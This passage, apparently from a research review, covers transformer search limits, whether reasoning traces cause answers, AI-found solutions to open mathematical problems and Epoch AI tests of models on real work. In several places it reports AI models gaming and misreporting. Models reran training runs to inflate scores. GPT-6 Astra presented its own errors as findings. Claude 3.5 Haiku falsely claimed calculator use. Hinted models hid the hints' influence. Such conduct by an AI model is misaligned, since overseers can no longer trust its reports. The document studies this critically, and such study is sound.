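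In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers learn to decide which pairs of points in a network are connected by a path, a task with a precise size limit. A two-layer transformer learned the task almost perfectly on random networks of 20 points but failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains of ten points. Their analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that this happens because the model can learn a shortcut, which treats two points as connected if both have many links, instead of an algorithm that follows links.

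They proved that the simplified transformer, with *L* layers and no negative weights, can handle every network whose paths need at most 3^*L* links, but not every network with longer paths. For two layers the limit is nine links, the length of a ten-point chain, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. Networks with longer paths in the training data had encouraged the shortcut, because the algorithm couldn't solve them. When trained only on networks within the limit, the simplified transformer learned the algorithm instead, and so did standard transformers.

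Whether a system uses an algorithm or heuristics therefore does not determine whether it is competent. Llama 3 8B's partial rules cover many of the about 500,000 sums with a total of at most 1,000, while a correct path-following algorithm can fail at ten links. Knowing the mechanism is most useful for predicting where a system will fail, because researchers can then test it on those instances.

### Larger models and longer searches

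Tracing even a tiny network takes a lot of manual work. For larger models, *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) introduces a task that a model can't solve without several steps of internal computation. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target, without writing anything before it answers. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch, so the model has to trace the connections between the centre and the target.

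A small transformer learned to do this for up to three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to do it for up to five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not train, managed seven. These figures are generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing. When the researchers instead trained models to write out a search that worked backwards from the target, the models solved problems with 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

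The limit seems to come more from what models learn in training than from what transformers can compute. Models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite small transformers that reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a search method that a transformer with *k* layers can learn from suitable written examples. The method looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps with eight layers.

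Internal patterns that look like search need the same controls as behaviour. Some experimental models reason in internal numbers instead of words, and researchers had reported signs that these models use breadth-first search, exploring all branches one step at a time. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared such models with controls that lacked the proposed mechanism. The controls showed the same patterns or reversed ones, so the patterns alone could not establish how the models worked.

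### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A reasoning model's written trace is easier to inspect than its neurons. DeepSeek R1's traces on SAT formulas often look like backtracking, but this doesn't show that the steps are valid, that the answer depends on them, or that they match the model's internal computation.

Validity is the easiest of these to check. A complete backtracking search without errors proves its answer, however the model produced the search. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can decide 3-SAT by writing out backtracking steps. The networks they trained on such steps did well on unfamiliar formulas of the sizes used in training, but had limited success on longer ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked traces on school mathematics by machine and found that correct answers can follow invalid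 derivations, which don't justify them.

Researchers have to change a reasoning trace to find out whether the answer depends on it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen3 models and collected 45,000 responses to 50 questions. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge this. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers replaced an image-based navigation model's reasoning with a plausible but wrong version, and the model's decisions became far worse.

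These experiments show that models follow the text in their context, but not that a model's own text contains the computation that determines its answer. The model might reach an answer first and then write reasoning consistent with it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator when, according to Anthropic's trace, it had guessed.

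*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a stricter test. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, meaningless text of the same length should help less than the real steps, and the answer should not be fixed inside the model before the written steps reach it.

### Traces as records of thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that people should not read traces as thoughts at all. Their best evidence comes from transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps of A*, a standard search method, so a program could check whether the transformers' own traces were valid. A trace's validity was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

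The researchers then trained networks on examples where each maze came with the search steps for a different maze. Accuracy was at least as high as before, and dipped only when the training data mixed right and wrong steps. Long traces weren't a sign of hard problems either. On grids with no walls, where A* needs hardly any search, a network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces and still failed. In another experiment by the group, seeing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

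One reply is that the written steps must help produce the answer on hard problems. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models learned to look at most five steps ahead when trained without written steps, but solved 20-step problems when trained to write out the search. GPT-5.4's score on logic puzzles also tripled in its thinking mode. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) suggests that a model can use its trace as working memory, recording the state of a search and reading it back later. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the extra text helps models, but deny that its apparent meaning shows how a model reached its answer.

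The maze results support a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from them. Steps copied from a different maze contain no information about the current one, so the networks trained on them must have found the path internally, perhaps with the help of the extra computation that writing the steps allows. They could do this because the mazes were easy enough for them. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve internally, the text has to contain the intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

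A direct test of R1 would use formulas that it can't solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could change the value of one variable halfway through that reasoning and see whether the later steps and the answer change accordingly. Outsiders can do this only with open models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release their models' full traces.

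## Unsolved problems and real work as tests

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so hidden reasoning traces matter less when a model settles an open question. Unlike with a benchmark, the model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had one. The proof's correctness also doesn't depend on where the question came from, whereas a benchmark score depends on the distribution of instances.

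Both advantages concern the theorem. To learn about the model, we have to treat each open question as one instance of the much wider problem of settling mathematical questions, and ask how those instances got into the sample.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

A spinning globe moves nearly all of its points but carries its axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something like the axis always exists in infinitely many dimensions. The points are now infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator is a linear rule that moves these points without stretching any of them by more than some fixed factor. The question is whether every operator carries some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. (A closed subspace contains every point that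 its members come arbitrarily close to.)

For example, one operator shifts each list one place to the right and puts a 0 in front. It turns every list that begins with 0 into another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace, even though the operator doesn't map any line into itself.

In December 2026 Anthropic published an operator with no invariant subspace, which settles the invariant subspace problem. An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The paper is only five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

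Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt this version and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. A computer can't tell whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, so the auditors compared the two themselves. The comparison mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for some Banach spaces, a wider family in which points have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. The auditors confirmed that the new theorem covers the original, harder case.

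Three years earlier, the mathematician Per Enflo had posted a proof of the opposite answer. The proof was 13 pages long and cited one source (Brownlowe, 2023, *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*). The counterexample implies that Enflo's proof contains a mistake.

### Faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to 0, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two places on a map of one-way roads, and its textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. After decades of failed attempts to lower either exponent, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could, and used the two assumptions to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

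*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

Both results come from a new way to multiply tables of numbers. Multiplying a table with *N* rows and *D* columns by one with *D* rows and *N* columns gives *N*² entries, each the sum of *D* products. Suppose a program needs only *N*²/√*D* of those entries. Computing them one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and computing the whole table takes at least *N*². The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps if *D* is much smaller than *N*. It adapts a 1982 method that splits a multiplication into smaller and smaller ones, skipping those that contribute only to unwanted entries.

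Other researchers had already reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a task of this kind, as evidence that the task was hard, but those reductions now make both problems faster to solve.

The practical gain is negligible. If we ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, the 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the algorithm to halve the steps.

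An Anthropic employee gave an internal Claude model some open problems in the theory of cryptography, including one about schemes that rely on the difficulty of a related problem. The model was supposed to verify and improve the schemes. Instead, it found a fast algorithm for the problem they relied on, first for average instances and then for all of them. It wrote 16 million tokens without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, replaced one step with known translations, and worked out further consequences. Afterwards, an Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean.

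Claude is unlikely to have recalled this result from memory, because the literature it had learned from mostly treated the two assumptions as true. But that literature contained most of the ingredients, including the 1982 method and translations like those used in the final paper. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication identities and failed. So Claude found a combination that experts had looked for and missed, which is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high score on an old exam.

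### How many problems, and who chose them

The new 3SUM algorithm works on every list of numbers of a reasonable size. Claude's own record is a handful of solved problems, and its success rate depends on how many others it tried. If a company tries 1,000 open problems with a model that has a 0.5% chance of solving each, the model has about an 88% chance of solving at least three. Another company with a far better model might try five problems and solve three, and both companies could make the same three announcements.

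Reports of solved problems rarely include the number of attempts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the cryptography question as one of several open problems given to the model, but they don't say how many there were or what happened with the rest.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) at least reports a failure. In August, an employee asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude didn't prove it but did improve a lower bound on the proportion of zeros that obey it. This was only one attempt, and the company presumably wrote about it because it produced a good result. The report was soon out of date, because a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November.

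People also choose the targets and keep models working on them. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical of its result on the zeros until it received encouraging prompts. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes prompts from another Anthropic project, in which a researcher complains that models don't try because they assume a problem is impossible. When Claude proposed an easier target, the researcher refused and asked for something worth publishing. The weaknesses that Claude found in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher are real. But an expert decided where to look and when to keep going, so the 3SUM session is better evidence of independent work.

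The solved problems may also have features in common that other problems lack. The clearest example is the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which concerns maps built from polynomials. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) can be undone by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levant Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but can't be undone. As The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out, one such map is enough to refute the conjecture. A reader can confirm the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points with the same output. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple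 with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that the result had been verified by the next morning.

The invariant subspace result, the 3SUM result and the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis each settle a question by constructing one thing, an operator or an algorithm. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP have to cover infinitely many cases, and there is no single object to find. These two results don't fit the explanation that the first three might suggest, which is that models are mainly good at searching for objects that are easy to test.

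Ease of checking is a more consistent feature of solved problems, but it would appear even if models were equally good at everything. A company can announce a proof once a computer has checked it. If the same model had a good idea for organising a hospital, nobody could confirm it quickly, and it would not make the news. Solved problems therefore can't show whether a model is weaker at work that is hard to check.

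### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as coding, analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the full standard on any task.

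A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show that it can do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Lawsen accused the Apple researchers of much the same mistake in their Tower of Hanoi test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a clean one.

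The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that needed judgement. In the November round, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own drafts would probably not have helped much.

The finding that no model passed any task makes models look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try and Epoch had begun to automate it. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Epoch could avoid this by keeping retired tasks in the total. Mathematics has the opposite selection effect, because researchers publish successes but few failures.

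The standard is also demanding. Hong and colleagues say that every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, but editors send back many first drafts by people. A comparison with people doing the same tasks is easier to interpret. The November round included one, in which two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

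### Rediscovering a training method

A second Epoch study comes closer to research on an open problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. The target was the improvement human researchers had recently achieved with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

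Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Because scores vary by chance, the best of ten independent runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level.

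Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without credit, but still fell short of the original. So the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea as well as having one.

This is a single task, and it has its own selection problem. SDPO is a published success, and other researchers presumably used as much computing time on ideas that failed. The study therefore compares each model's one attempt with a success picked from many human attempts. Giving ten human researchers the same 3,000 hours would show whether 15% is a poor result or an ordinary one. The inflated write-ups are more damaging than the 15% result, because someone has to recheck everything such a model reports.

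Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have. The evaluation group METR reached a similar view in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### General but uneven, or strong where checking is easy

How can a model that settles famous problems fail at planning an experiment? One reading is that its competence is general but uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The other reading is that models are strong where training examples are plentiful and a computer can mark the answers, because companies can then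 train them on millions of marked attempts. The two readings make different predictions:

| Observation | General but uneven | Strong where checking is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak areas of rival models | Differ from model to model | Mostly the same |
| More training on mathematics and code only | Improves open-ended work too | Barely changes open-ended work |
| Training with a new automatic checker for an open-ended task | Modest gain | Large gain |
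| Random sample of open problems | Successes of many kinds | Successes mostly where checking is easy |

Some weak areas do differ between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but also finds it poor at software engineering. On Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra came 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Rankings therefore depend on which work the testers choose, as the first reading would suggest.

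The gap between defined and open-ended tasks fits the second reading better, because it appeared across models from rival companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. The same model met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's tasks.

The second reading is consistent with the SDPO result if "easy to check" means that checking is fast and exact. A computer scored that task too, but each score took hours of computing and varied by chance, so feedback was slow and a useless method could look good. Lean rejects a wrong proof every time, however often a model resubmits it. On present evidence, the second reading explains more of the results than the first.

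Between October and November, the leading Fable model's score on work that computers can't grade rose from 65% to 82%, while the leading Astra model's stayed at 65%. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, either Fable became better at open-ended work in general or Anthropic had trained it on similar office tasks. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.
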